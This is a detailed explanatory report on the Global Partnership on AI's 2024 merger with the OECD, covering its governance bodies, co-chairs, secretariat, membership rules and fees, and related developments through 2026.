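# The OECD–GPAI partnership on AI since 2024: secretariat, co-chairs, membership and priorities

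## What GPAI was before 2024 and why it merged with the OECD's AI work

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI, pronounced "gee-pay") is an international body in which governments and appointed experts work on the responsible development and use of AI. Commentators often use the same abbreviation for "general-purpose AI", an unrelated term in European law. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded GPAI in June 2020 as a separate body, with a secretariat housed at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 38 member countries. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI policy. The merged body kept GPAI's name, but OECD staff run it under OECD rules, and by design most of its money comes from the OECD's budget. It now has 46 member countries besides the EU, according to the OECD's *About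 our work, partnerships and governance*.

### From a climate-style panel to a partnership

France and Canada announced GPAI's forerunner, an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, in June 2018. According to *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a Brookings Institution essay by former OECD director Andrew Wyckoff, the two governments wanted a counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. Under the AI panel's draft *Organizational fact sheet*, participating countries would "commit to consider and advance" its conclusions.

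Every G7 government except the United States backed the plan at the Biarritz summit in 2019. (Wyckoff dates the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year too early; they were in 2018 and 2019.) The United States joined as a founding member in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly, Wyckoff writes, to build a coalition that would isolate China. The name changed because the first Trump administration did not want it to resemble that of the climate panel. The United States also favoured the OECD as host and suggested the OECD AI Principles as the foundation, so GPAI has had ties to the OECD since it was founded.

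Those principles belong to the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which OECD countries adopted in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The G20 drew on them for its own AI principles a month later, as the OECD recounts in its timeline, and OECD countries updated them in 2024. They come in two sets of five. One set concerns how people should build and run AI systems:

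- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The other set is addressed to governments and covers investment in research, access to data and infrastructure, rules that leave room for experiment, training for workers, and international co-operation. Some principles are worded fairly concretely, such as the transparency principle, under which a person harmed by an AI system should get enough plain information about the system's logic to challenge the outcome. Countries had to endorse the principles to join GPAI, but membership created no legally binding duties.

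In their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the fifteen founders set GPAI the task of bridging "the gap between theory and practice on AI". They chose four themes: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They also added COVID-19 as an urgent topic.

### One partnership with two administrations

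GPAI's highest body was its Council, which met once a year at ministerial level and three times a year as an Executive Council of officials. The officials approved projects, budgets and the appointment of experts. A two-thirds majority could pass a decision over a member's objection. The lead chair rotated yearly, from Japan in 2023 to India in 2024, with Serbia to follow.

Below the Council, a Steering Committee included both governments and experts. It had five government and six non-government members when GPAI published its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). The Council changed this to six of each in November 2022, when it approved GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022).

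The Multistakeholder Experts Group did GPAI's substantive work. It had some 100 to 150 members from universities, companies, civil society, trade unions and international organisations. Governments nominated some of them and others put themselves forward. They served as individuals for three-year terms, unpaid, and GPAI asked them for six to eight hours a month. Each expert joined a working group on one of the four themes. The experts proposed projects, the Steering Committee assembled the proposals into a yearly work plan, and the Executive Council approved the plan. The experts then carried out the projects and published the results under their own responsibility.

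GPAI's secretariat at the OECD supported the governments by preparing meetings of the Council and the Steering Committee, keeping the records and handling applications for membership. Under the GPAI terms, it also co-ordinated administration across the partnership, but "not including any technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. The OECD had a permanent observer's seat in every GPAI body, but every GPAI publication had to carry a disclaimer that GPAI was a separate entity and did not speak for the OECD.

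GPAI's experts relied on two national centres, in Montreal and Paris. The federal and Quebec governments announced the creation of the Montreal centre, CEIMIA, in the Government of Canada's *Les gouvernements du Canada et du Québec et la communauté internationale s'unissent*. CEIMIA supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance. The Paris centre, at the French research institute Inria, supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. Japan later proposed a third centre, in Tokyo, and ministers approved it in December 2023. It opened on 1 July 2024 at the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), which announced it that day in *Establishment of GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024). GPAI ceased to be a separate body two days later.

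### How the hosting agreement ran out

The merger began largely as a problem with the agreement that kept GPAI's secretariat at the OECD. That agreement, a memorandum of understanding between Canada, France and the OECD, was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members spent part of 2023 negotiating a new one and failed. They then supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, to give themselves time to find a lasting arrangement. GPAI (2024) recorded the failed negotiations without explaining them in its concept note of 26 June 2024, which set out the merger and the steps that led to it.

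Ministers at the New Delhi summit of December 2023 welcomed the chair's proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future. They seemed to want something quite different from the merger that followed. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they promised to strengthen its "independent and unique identity", and named the OECD only as one of several bodies GPAI should engage with, alongside the G7, the G20 and UNESCO.

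The working group, initially 18 members, met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it put two options to the Executive Council:

1. GPAI would keep its governance as it was and move its secretariat out of the OECD.
2. GPAI and the OECD would create a joint body under the GPAI name.

The options did not include keeping GPAI separate with a secretariat at the OECD, an arrangement the members had just failed to renew. A member that valued GPAI's independence would therefore have had to vote for finding a new host, and presumably new terms and funding, within four months.

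The Executive Council chose the joint body the same day and set four priorities for it: keeping GPAI's identity and brand, including a wide range of countries, serving its members, and making it easy to work with experts, including the national centres.

According to the concept note, the merger would simplify funding because the money would come through the OECD's ordinary budget rules, and nobody would have to negotiate another memorandum just to fund the partnership. GPAI also expected to save money by ending "two separate but overlapping Secretariats", which would bring the total bill below the EUR 54 000 that each member was then contributing.

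The changes members requested show what they were uneasy about. On 4 June the Executive Council approved the proposal on condition that the text be clearer about the role of the national centres. One member then asked for further wording on budget oversight and on "equal footing", the rule that countries outside the OECD have the same rights in the partnership as those inside it. The Executive Council approved the final version on 26 June, four days before the hosting agreement expired, and sent it to ministers for written approval by 28 June, with silence counting as consent. GPAI's rules normally allowed two weeks for objections, though the lead chair could shorten that.

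India then held an extra summit, which the Tokyo centre's host, NICT (2024), described as ad hoc. Jitin Prasada, an Indian minister of state, chaired the ministerial meeting on 3 July. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, attended, as the Indian government reported in the Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (2024). In the New Delhi Declaration, the ministers of GPAI (2024) announced an "integrated partnership" of all OECD and GPAI members, which the OECD (2024) counted as 44 countries. Three paragraphs earlier, they had recalled their December pledge to GPAI's independent identity. The two statements are consistent only if "identity" means the name and the equal standing of members, which is roughly what the concept note protected, because the merger ended GPAI's institutional independence.

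### Wyckoff's diagnosis, and another one

The merger came when it did because an agreement had expired. The fullest public explanation of why members preferred merging to moving out is Wyckoff's essay of September 2024. He blamed weaknesses in GPAI's structure, budget and mission.

Wyckoff argues that Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership and had built one. Their two centres organised all the substantive work, he says, so other members felt little ownership and had no clear way to contribute. This overstates the centres' formal role, which was to provide operational and administrative help, while the Executive Council, where every member sat, approved each project. His point still holds in a weaker form, because whoever funds the work tends to control it. As late as November 2023, the basic yearly funding for projects came from Canada and France,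 according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), and any new project needed a sponsor as well.

Wyckoff is most convincing on the budget. To attract members, GPAI's founders had let them expect that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. He writes that the resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover and the loss of GPAI's early momentum. Other governments could hardly help by funding the centres, since it is "nearly impossible" for one government to give money to another. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. At EUR 54 000 each, GPAI's 29 members would have provided about EUR 1.6 million a year if all had paid in full. This is far less than Wyckoff's figure, though the comparison is rough because these contributions covered only the secretariat.

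Wyckoff thought the confusion over mission did the most damage. Experts joined believing they would recommend policy to governments. The United States and some large European countries had insisted from the start that governments would make policy, in places like the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. The founding papers support his account. Under the French draft for the original panel, countries would commit to advancing the panel's conclusions, while the 2022 terms confined GPAI to applying the OECD principles "rather than" developing "high-level AI norms or policy". Wyckoff said the confusion frustrated experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile, the OECD's own expert network produced work that governments used, such as a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems.

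So the merger seemed to him to address all three problems. Members' regular dues to the OECD would steady the budget, and voluntary contributions would fund particular projects. GPAI's work would feed directly into the OECD working party where governments negotiate AI policy. And the OECD would gain six countries from outside its membership.

Wyckoff is hardly a neutral judge. He ran the OECD's science, technology and innovation directorate for more than a decade, and Brookings' *Andrew Wyckoff* lists GPAI among the entities the directorate hosted in his time. He retired in July 2023, according to the OECD's *Andrew Wyckoff*, eight months before GPAI chose the merger. His inside knowledge makes him worth reading on budgets and staff, but his background also makes it unsurprising that he found the OECD had done the useful work and should take over the rest.

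The experts saw the problem differently. Joanna Shields, who chaired them until 2022, wrote in that year's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* that GPAI needed to empower its experts: "We need to trust them, listen to them". The report's main request was that governments strengthen their relationship with the experts and adopt some of the projects, by joining the groups that steered them or paying to scale them up. On this view, governments were not using research that already existed, which could be fixed without changing who hosted the secretariat.

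Her successor, Inma Martinez, reported 18 projects delivered in 2023. That year the American members also prompted the experts to hold an emergency meeting on generative AI, and G7 leaders asked GPAI for practical projects to support their Hiroshima process on advanced AI. This record seems inconsistent with Wyckoff's "dearth". However, the experts were assessing their own work, and the number of projects doesn't show whether anyone used them. Thirteen projects from the 2023 plan also carried over into 2024, so some "delivered" projects may not have been finished. Still, the G7 request suggests that its governments considered GPAI of some use.

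Shields and Wyckoff both describe experts whose work did not reach policymakers. Wyckoff wanted to connect the two groups by putting GPAI inside the OECD, where policymakers already met, while Shields wanted governments to change their habits.

CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, perhaps had the most to lose from the merger. Its *Rapport d'activités* (2025) presents the merger as a transition to work within, and lists among the centre's achievements a hub for running international AI projects that it organised during the change.

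An older reservation concerned the OECD itself. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a paper from around the time of GPAI's launch, argues that the OECD's AI forum could become the undisputed centre of global AI policymaking only if it found a way to represent the whole international community officially. The merger went a little way towards that by bringing in Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore on equal terms, but China remained outside.

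## Who runs the partnership: ministers, co-chairs and the OECD secretariat

The merged GPAI has three governing bodies. Ministers meet in a Council, all members meet in a Plenary, and a smaller Steering Group prepares the Plenary's decisions. One country or a pair of countries chairs all three for a year at a time, while permanent OECD staff organise the meetings and carry out the work programme. GPAI set out this structure in its June 2024 concept note, which the OECD still refers readers to. The Plenary has since kept roughly to this plan, but ministers have met less often than planned.

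### Three bodies and the consensus rule

The Plenary takes GPAI's decisions. It approves the work programme and the budget, admits new members, and clears reports for publication under GPAI's name. Under the concept note, it meets at least twice a year, in Paris or in a member country, and delegates can join online. They should receive documents three weeks ahead and can take decisions between meetings by written procedure. The first Plenary took place in November 2024 and the second in June 2025, at the OECD's conference centre in Paris, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Center's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025).

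The Steering Group was meant to meet more often, perhaps once a month, to draft agendas and proposals. It makes no decisions. Each year the Plenary picks the group's government members from the countries that want to take part. They sit with representatives of business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community, one person from each of the three national expert centres, and the co-chairs of the expert working groups. Anyone in the group can propose a project. The old Steering Committee was split evenly between governments and others, but the concept note does not require this for the new group.

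For the rest of 2024, GPAI planned to fill the government seats with the governments on its own Steering Committee and those in the bureau, the small group that steers the OECD's working party on AI governance (AIGO). Together, these were fifteen countries and the EU. France was in neither group, although it had co-founded GPAI and the French expert centre, Inria, had its own seat.

The Council is the most senior body, but it decides less than the Plenary. Ministers give the work programme "high-level direction" and endorse what the Plenary has already agreed, such as a new member or a report. GPAI expected them to meet once a year and adopt a declaration, though members could change the frequency.

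The Plenary decides by consensus, which in practice means a proposal passes if no member objects. Before the merger, two-thirds of GPAI's members could override an objection. The concept note includes no such override, so any one of the 47 members (46 countries and the EU) can hold up a budget, a report or an application to join.

The stakeholder groups, the expert centres and the working-group co-chairs all attend the Plenary as observers, and other countries and international organisations can do so if the members agree. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* says observers contribute to discussion "albeit without decision-making power". Members don't normally vote either, so the practical difference is that only members can stop a decision by objecting.

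### How consensus worked in Belgrade

The Council's first meeting after the merger announcement took place in Belgrade on 4 December 2024. It lasted two and a half hours and dealt mainly with a declaration that delegates had already negotiated. According to the summary record (GPAI, 2024), someone suggested adding a reference to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Jelena Begović, the Serbian minister in the chair, replied that members had not fully agreed on this during the drafting, and proposed keeping the negotiated text. She added that GPAI's collaboration with UNESCO remained important.

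In the Belgrade Declaration, GPAI (2024) promised closer collaboration with "other international organisations" but did not mention UNESCO. The record does not include the names of the members who objected to mentioning it, or their reasons. UNESCO's representative at the meeting, Tawfik Jelassi, had no power to insist that the reference be included.

Another disagreement was settled with a footnote. One delegation accepted the declaration's references to gender gaps but used the footnote to record that it understood "gender" as defined in the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, which refers to two sexes, male and female. This allowed the delegation to accept the text without accepting other governments' interpretation of the word. A footnote could not have settled the UNESCO question, because members disagreed about whether to include the reference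 at all.

The ministers did not complete the declaration's adoption that day because one delegation needed more time for approvals at home. The Council agreed that the declaration would count as adopted only when every delegation had completed its procedures. The text also confirmed that the body's official name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". The merger five months earlier was supposed to have kept that name.

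According to the list of delegations in the record, thirty-six countries and the EU confirmed a head of delegation, so several members had none listed. Business, the technical community and trade unions each had a representative on the list. Civil society had no separate representative listed, although the concept note also entitles it to attend.

### One pair of chairs for all three bodies

Since 2025, whoever chairs the Plenary also chairs the Steering Group and the Council. The concept note gives no reason for this, but the practical advantage is fairly clear, since the same governments prepare a proposal, seek members' agreement on it and present it to ministers, with no handover between stages.

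GPAI also expects the chairs to host Council meetings, either at home or in Paris, and to pay the costs, which its regular budget does not cover. Other arrangements are possible, but by default the ministers' annual meeting depends on what one or two governments are willing to spend.

The Plenary names the next year's chair or co-chairs by consensus at its last meeting of the year. The merger partly determined the first two pairs. India was already GPAI's lead chair in 2024, and Slovakia became co-chair because it chaired AIGO, the OECD working party. Serbia followed India under GPAI's old rotation, and Slovakia stayed on as co-chair. Singapore and Korea took over for 2026, as the Korean news site DigitalToday reported.

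| Period | Co-chairs | Representatives at ministerial level |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | India and Slovakia | Jitin Prasada (India) |
| 2025 | Serbia and Slovakia | Jelena Begović (Serbia); Ivan Ivančin, state secretary (Slovakia) |
| 2026 | Singapore and Korea | Josephine Teo (Singapore); Bae Kyunghoon (Korea) |

Each pair of co-chairs has included one OECD country and one from outside the OECD. The concept note does not require this from 2025 on, and any member country or the EU can serve. It may be how members put the principle of equal footing into practice. The arrangement is generous to countries outside the OECD, which have held half of the chairs but make up far less than half of the membership.

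GPAI appears not to have announced its 2027 chairs by early December 2026, and it may not have chosen them yet. The OECD's *GPAI expert workshop on AI assurance* lists a workshop on 8 December 2026 at the OECD's conference centre, open to GPAI delegates. Expert workshops have accompanied earlier Plenaries, so the year's last Plenary could well fall in the same week.

### The annual Council that slipped

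GPAI ministers met in Paris on 9 February 2025, the day before the AI Action Summit opened there, though apparently not as the annual Council. France hosted the meeting with Serbia and Slovakia. More than 50 ministers took part, according to a Romanian account, Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*. France had also invited about 20 other states, and several UN bodies and the African Union attended. Emmanuel Macron, Justin Trudeau and the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, presented the conclusions.

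The formal Council was due later that year. In Belgrade the members had committed to meeting next in Bratislava, and Ivančin announced the plan there (Galjuš, *Slovakia wants to continue leading global AI governance*). By May 2025 Slovakia had detailed the plan in a note to EU telecoms ministers (Council of the European Union, *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council*, 2025). The note described a two-day summit on 25–26 November that would include a ministerial Council. The first day would cover the future of AI, computing power, energy and data, and the second would cover investment, safety, farming and jobs. Ministers would adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" to guide GPAI's work in 2026, and a bureau of Serbia and Slovakia would help prepare it.

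There is no sign that this Council took place. As of June 2026, the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* listed no declaration after Belgrade's. GPAI's Plenary did meet that November, but in Paris from the 12th to the 14th, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025).

Bratislava did host a large AI event on 24–26 November, which covered the summit's planned dates and the day before. Slovakia's education ministry organised it with the OECD, according to STVR's *BratislavAI Forum 2025* (2025). Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, reported that it combined a high-level AI summit, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on education and skills. It also marked 25 years since Slovakia joined the OECD. Cormann attended, along with ministers and officials from nearly 40 countries, according to TASR's *Drucker* (2025).

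The high-level summit may have absorbed some of the GPAI programme, though a different ministry ran it (Ivančin belonged to the ministry for investment and digital affairs), and Cedefop's account of the event is about education and does not mention a GPAI Council. Neither Slovakia nor the OECD seems to have explained publicly what happened to the original plan. Cost, scheduling and disagreement over the declaration are all possible reasons, but there is no public evidence for one over the others.

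The next documented Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, more than fourteen months after Belgrade, with Teo and Bae as chairs. Chairs were expected to host their own Council, but India's electronics and IT ministry hosted this one during the country's AI Impact Summit, probably because many ministers were already coming to New Delhi. According to the OECD, the session was closed to the public and lasted a morning.

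After ministers met in Bratislava, GPAI (2026) published a *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* rather than a declaration. In it, Teo and Bae reported what ministers had welcomed, including two new members, and which projects they had highlighted. A summary is easier to produce than a declaration because the chairs issue it in their own names and don't need every government to agree on the wording, but it also commits the other governments to less. The co-chairs wrote that GPAI's work was "guided by the 2024 GPAI Belgrade Declaration", which suggests that ministers had not adopted a newer one in Bratislava.

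The OECD now describes the Council as meeting "regularly". That is a safer word than "annually", given the record so far.

### The secretariat and its heads

GPAI's secretariat belongs to the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, which only hosted it before the merger. Under Wyckoff, the directorate had 200 staff and an annual budget of EUR 20 million, according to his CV, published by Brookings (2023).

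The merger gave the secretariat a much larger role. The old secretariat had to stay out of the substance of the experts' work, but the new one carries out the work programme under the members' direction, which includes drafting reports in consultation with experts. It also convenes the Plenary and Steering Group, organises the Council with the chairs, co-ordinates the expert community and runs GPAI's databases. It can invite experts of its own choosing to fill gaps left by the members' nominations.

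Elizabeth Thomas-Raynaud led the old secretariat from August 2020. She came from the International Chamber of Commerce, and in 2023 the OECD asked her to set up a new technology forum, according to the OECD's *Elizabeth Thomas-Raynaud*. It is less clear who ran the secretariat between then and the merger. Alan Paic presented GPAI at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in 2023, according to Digital Watch's automatically generated report *GPAI*, but this does not prove that he headed its staff.

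After the merger, responsibility passed to the OECD's division for AI and emerging digital technologies. Karine Perset was its acting head by December 2024, when she reported to ministers in Belgrade, and SCAI's *Karine Perset* (2025), dated April, lists her under the same title. She came from the OECD's side of the merger and had been presenting the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems since at least February 2021.

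Sara Rendtorff-Smith has headed the division since January 2026. She previously advised Denmark's mission to the United Nations on technology and security, led applied research on AI policy at MIT, and worked in peacekeeping and humanitarian operations (OECD, *Sara Rendtorff-Smith*). Perset became her deputy and still oversees GPAI (OECD, *Karine Perset*). Both work under Jerry Sheehan, who heads the directorate and joined the OECD in 2023 after a long career in US science policy (OECD, *Jerry Sheehan*).

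GPAI no longer seems to have its own chief. Perset's job also covers the OECD's AI policy observatory and its technology forum, according to the OECD's *2024 GPAI Summit Serbia*. The Belgrade record lists seven people as "Secretariat", including Sheehan himself. Members should probably have expected this when they agreed to end the duplication between two secretariats, but it means that the people who serve GPAI also look after the rest of the OECD's AI work.

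### Staff who stay and chairs who leave

The secretariat staff have no formal power to make decisions. Members approve the programme, the budget and each report, and a single objection is enough to block any of these. The staff have influence because they write the proposals that members then discuss.

The timing of the work plan strengthens that influence. In Belgrade, Perset gave ministers a first outline of projects for 2025. In November 2025 the secretariat put its proposals for 2026 to the Plenary, as NICT reported, some weeks before Singapore and Korea began their year. New chairs therefore start with a programme that staff and members have largely shaped already. By June 2026 the Plenary was reviewing projects under a "2025-2026 Workplan", according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026), a period that spans two sets of chairs. (NICT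 calls that meeting the fifth Plenary, although the known dates make it the fourth. Either another one took place or somebody miscounted.)

The priorities that Teo and Bae reported from New Delhi are consistent with this. Several extend databases that OECD staff already run, and the secretariat had proposed another, on AI agents, the previous November. This doesn't prove that ministers were following the staff, because they may have liked the projects anyway, and the summary includes little about what they rejected.

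Chairs matter more when members disagree or when somebody has to bring ministers together. Begović's handling of the UNESCO suggestion kept ministers from reopening a text their delegations had already negotiated. Teo and Bae had the right to sum up a meeting of more than 40 members in their own words. Chairs also lead the Steering Group, where a determined government could push its own project. GPAI publishes too little about those meetings to show whether any has.

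The permanent staff probably have more say over GPAI's ordinary work, and the chairs over its politics. A government that wanted to change the programme would need to start well before its year as chair. Slovakia had more time than most, as co-chair from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, but the Council it planned seems never to have met, and the expert centres had no Bratislava Declaration to guide them. NICT's *Report on Participation in the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) shows that the centres still reported progress on their projects in New Delhi.

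## Who belongs, how a country joins and what it pays

Of GPAI's 46 member countries, 38 belong to the OECD, and 16 of those came in only because of the merger.

| Group | Countries |
|---|---|
| OECD countries in GPAI before the merger (22) | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Czechia, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Korea, Mexico, Netherlands, New Zealand, Poland, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States |
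| OECD countries that came in with the merger (16) | Austria, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Switzerland |
| Non-OECD countries in GPAI before the merger (6) | Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia, Singapore |
| Non-OECD countries that joined in February 2026 (2) | Malta, Saudi Arabia |

GPAI therefore grew from 28 countries to 44 in July 2024, and all 16 new countries were OECD members. The non-OECD share fell from 21% (6 of 28) to 14% (6 of 44), then rose to 17% (8 of 46) when Malta and Saudi Arabia joined. The OECD still gave the total as 46 in September 2026, and there is no sign that any country has joined or left since February.

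Non-OECD countries now make up a smaller share of the members, but any one of them can block a decision because the Plenary works by consensus. Under GPAI's old two-thirds rule, blocking a decision required objections from ten of the 29 members, so the six non-OECD countries could not do it by themselves.

The membership is still heavily European. Twenty-three of the 46 member countries are in the EU, and the EU also takes part in its own right under a protocol to the OECD's founding convention. Senegal is the only African member.

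### What equal footing covers

The merger put six countries that were not OECD members into a body run by the OECD. OECD committees normally consist of member countries, and other governments take part by invitation. Without a special rule, India, a founder of GPAI and its chair at the time, could have been limited to taking part by invitation.

In the concept note, GPAI defined equal footing as "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect of the operation" of the partnership. This covers discussions and decisions, the work programme, and the admission of new members and observers. Members can agree on their own working methods by consensus.

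GPAI follows the OECD's rules of procedure, financial regulations and data protection rules. Its members approve its budget together, but that budget then becomes part of the overall OECD budget, which OECD countries adopt. Brazil, for example, belongs to GPAI but not to the OECD, so it can block a GPAI budget but has no vote if OECD countries decide to spend less on AI.

Equal footing was also meant to extend to secretariat jobs. In June 2024 GPAI wrote that arrangements were "being put in place" to make nationals of every member country eligible for these posts, which implies that some were not eligible before. The OECD does not seem to have announced whether this change took effect. It would matter more than an ordinary staffing rule because the secretariat writes most of the proposals that members discuss.

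### Conditions and procedure

A country that wants to join has to meet three conditions and keep meeting them afterwards, according to the OECD:

- It adheres to the OECD Recommendation on AI.
- It plays an active part in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights", at home and internationally.
- It can nominate experts who know enough about AI to inform GPAI's work.

To meet the first condition, new applicants must adhere to the Recommendation. By December 2023, eight countries outside the OECD had done so: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine (OECD, 2024). India, Senegal and Serbia had not, although they were already in GPAI. They had instead accepted a word-for-word copy of the principles in GPAI's old terms of reference, which GPAI treated as sufficient when it merged.

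The other two conditions are matters of judgement and have no published threshold. The concept note also has no procedure for suspending a member that stops meeting the conditions. Under the consensus rule, that member could presumably object to its own suspension.

The application itself has four steps:

1. The government emails the secretariat to express interest, which it can do at any time.
2. The secretariat makes a preliminary examination. It may then invite the country to complete an application form, and to attend GPAI meetings while members consider the application.
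3. Members receive the form as the country submitted it and decide by consensus.
4. GPAI invites the country to become a member, and the country exchanges letters with the OECD to formalise this.

The letters go to and from the OECD presumably because GPAI is no longer a separate body that could sign them.

Saudi Arabia met the first condition in June 2025 by adhering to the Recommendation, one of ten non-OECD countries to have done so, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) represented the country then and also led its entry into GPAI. Ministers welcomed Saudi Arabia as a member in New Delhi on 20 February 2026.

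Malta's entry shows that members decide on an application before ministers welcome the new country. On 13 February, a week before the Council met, Malta's economy ministry announced in *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) that GPAI had formally accepted the country's application. The last known Plenary before that was in November 2025, so members accepted Malta either there or by written procedure afterwards.

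Malta and Saudi Arabia both hoped to gain commercially from joining. Malta's economy minister, Silvio Schembri, expected access to international expertise and better conditions for AI start-ups. Saudi Arabia expected to attract more foreign investment, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026), which cited the state press agency.

### Saudi Arabia and the human-rights condition

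Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy that has imprisoned people for social media posts, so its admission is the clearest test so far of what "grounded in human rights" requires.

Before the merger, GPAI's *Frame for the Letter of intent* included a question about laws and policies on digital surveillance and online content restrictions, and another about privacy. Applicants had up to 150 words for each answer. It is unclear whether the current form includes these questions and, if it does, how Saudi Arabia answered them.

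If members disagreed about admitting Saudi Arabia, they seem to have done so privately. The co-chairs' summary, OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026), mentions no debate about either new member and calls expansion "on the basis of shared values" an important objective. One objection would have kept Saudi Arabia out, so every member at least tolerated its entry.

Saudi officials emphasised how active the country had been. Zawya reported that SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, said the country had submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's AI policy observatory, the third-highest number in the world. He also hoped to extend AI risk monitoring to the Middle East. The number of policies is good evidence of an active role but weak evidence about human rights, because it doesn't show what the policies allow the state to do.

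Members may have thought it better to have Saudi Arabia, with its large AI ambitions, inside the partnership than outside it. Saudi Arabia is also GPAI's first Arab member, which supports GPAI's claim to be global. But admitting the country makes the human-rights condition look easier to meet, and later applicants with poor human-rights records can now cite its admission as a precedent.

### Croatia and other possible members

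Croatia is the best-documented candidate. On 23 January 2026 its ministry for justice and digital transformation proposed a government decision to join (Vlada Republike Hrvatske, *Prijedlog odluke o davanju suglasnosti za pristupanje Republike Hrvatske Globalnom partnerstvu*, 2026). The decision would authorise the ministry to express interest and send a letter of intent, and make it responsible for nominating experts and paying the annual fee.

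The proposal is inconsistent about when the ministry completes the application form. In the decision itself, the ministry does this after GPAI's members have reached consensus, but in the explanatory notes, as in the OECD's procedure, the form comes first.

In slides from that February, the Croatian government described accession as under way. Croatia was not yet a member in September, and it is not clear how far its application has progressed.

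Croatia is also trying to join the OECD. Glas Hrvatske reported that the country had met the requirements of 20 of the 25 committees involved and that Prime Minister Andrej Plenković expected to complete the process in 2026. *Ulazak u OECD zaokružit će hrvatske strateške interese* (Jerković, 2026) still described entry as a future event in October 2026. As an OECD member, Croatia would not have to pay the separate GPAI fee, because it would contribute to the OECD's core budget. Joining the OECD might not automatically bring GPAI membership, though, because the merger covered countries that were in the OECD at the time and the concept note has no rule for those that join later.

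Indonesia, another OECD candidate, received an invitation to the GPAI summit planned for Bratislava in November 2025, according to ANTARA (2025). Ministers can invite outside countries to discuss particular themes, so the invitation was not in itself a step towards membership. Indonesia's deputy digital minister, Nezar Patria, was interested in how other countries make AI policy, as his government was finalising its rules.

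### Who pays for the secretariat

Under the concept note, most of the secretariat's funding comes from the core budget of the OECD's AI programme. All OECD countries contribute to that budget and pay no separate GPAI fee. Members outside the OECD pay EUR 20 000 a year, 63% less than the EUR 54 000 that members contributed under the old arrangement. A non-OECD country that already takes part in the OECD's AIGO working party pays only the GPAI fee.

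The combined annual fees of the six original non-OECD members fell from EUR 324 000 to EUR 120 000. With Malta and Saudi Arabia included, fees should bring in EUR 160 000 a year if everyone pays. That is less than 1% of the OECD science and technology directorate's EUR 20 million annual budget under Wyckoff, so GPAI has little financial reason to recruit members. Members can also make voluntary contributions to a project or to the annual Council meeting, whose host otherwise pays for it.

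The low fee makes it easier for poorer countries to join. But GPAI now depends on OECD countries' willingness to fund the OECD, and the United States is the most obvious risk to that funding.

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, listed in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The list includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the original model for GPAI, but not the OECD or GPAI itself. The United States remains a GPAI member, though Trump wrote that his review of further findings was "ongoing".

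Congress could also end US funding without a formal withdrawal. In July 2025 Republicans introduced a bill to do this, mainly because of the OECD's work on a global minimum tax and digital taxes, according to Financial News' *US Leaving International Organizations One After Another... Pulling Out of OECD Too?* (2025). In October 2026, Ruhl (2026) reported in *Zašto bi OECD trebalo vratiti korijenima, a ne napustiti?* that some US officials still wanted to reduce or end the funding. Ruhl, a former delegate to the OECD, opposed this and wanted the organisation to return to its economic work and help its members compete with China.

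If the United States stopped paying, GPAI could lose part of its budget even if the country remained a member. Fees from non-OECD countries would be far too small to cover a serious shortfall.

### The alternative in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. Ethiopia and Pakistan are among the founders, and neither belongs to GPAI. Pakistan presented its membership as a way to help close the AI divide affecting the Global South, according to Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026).

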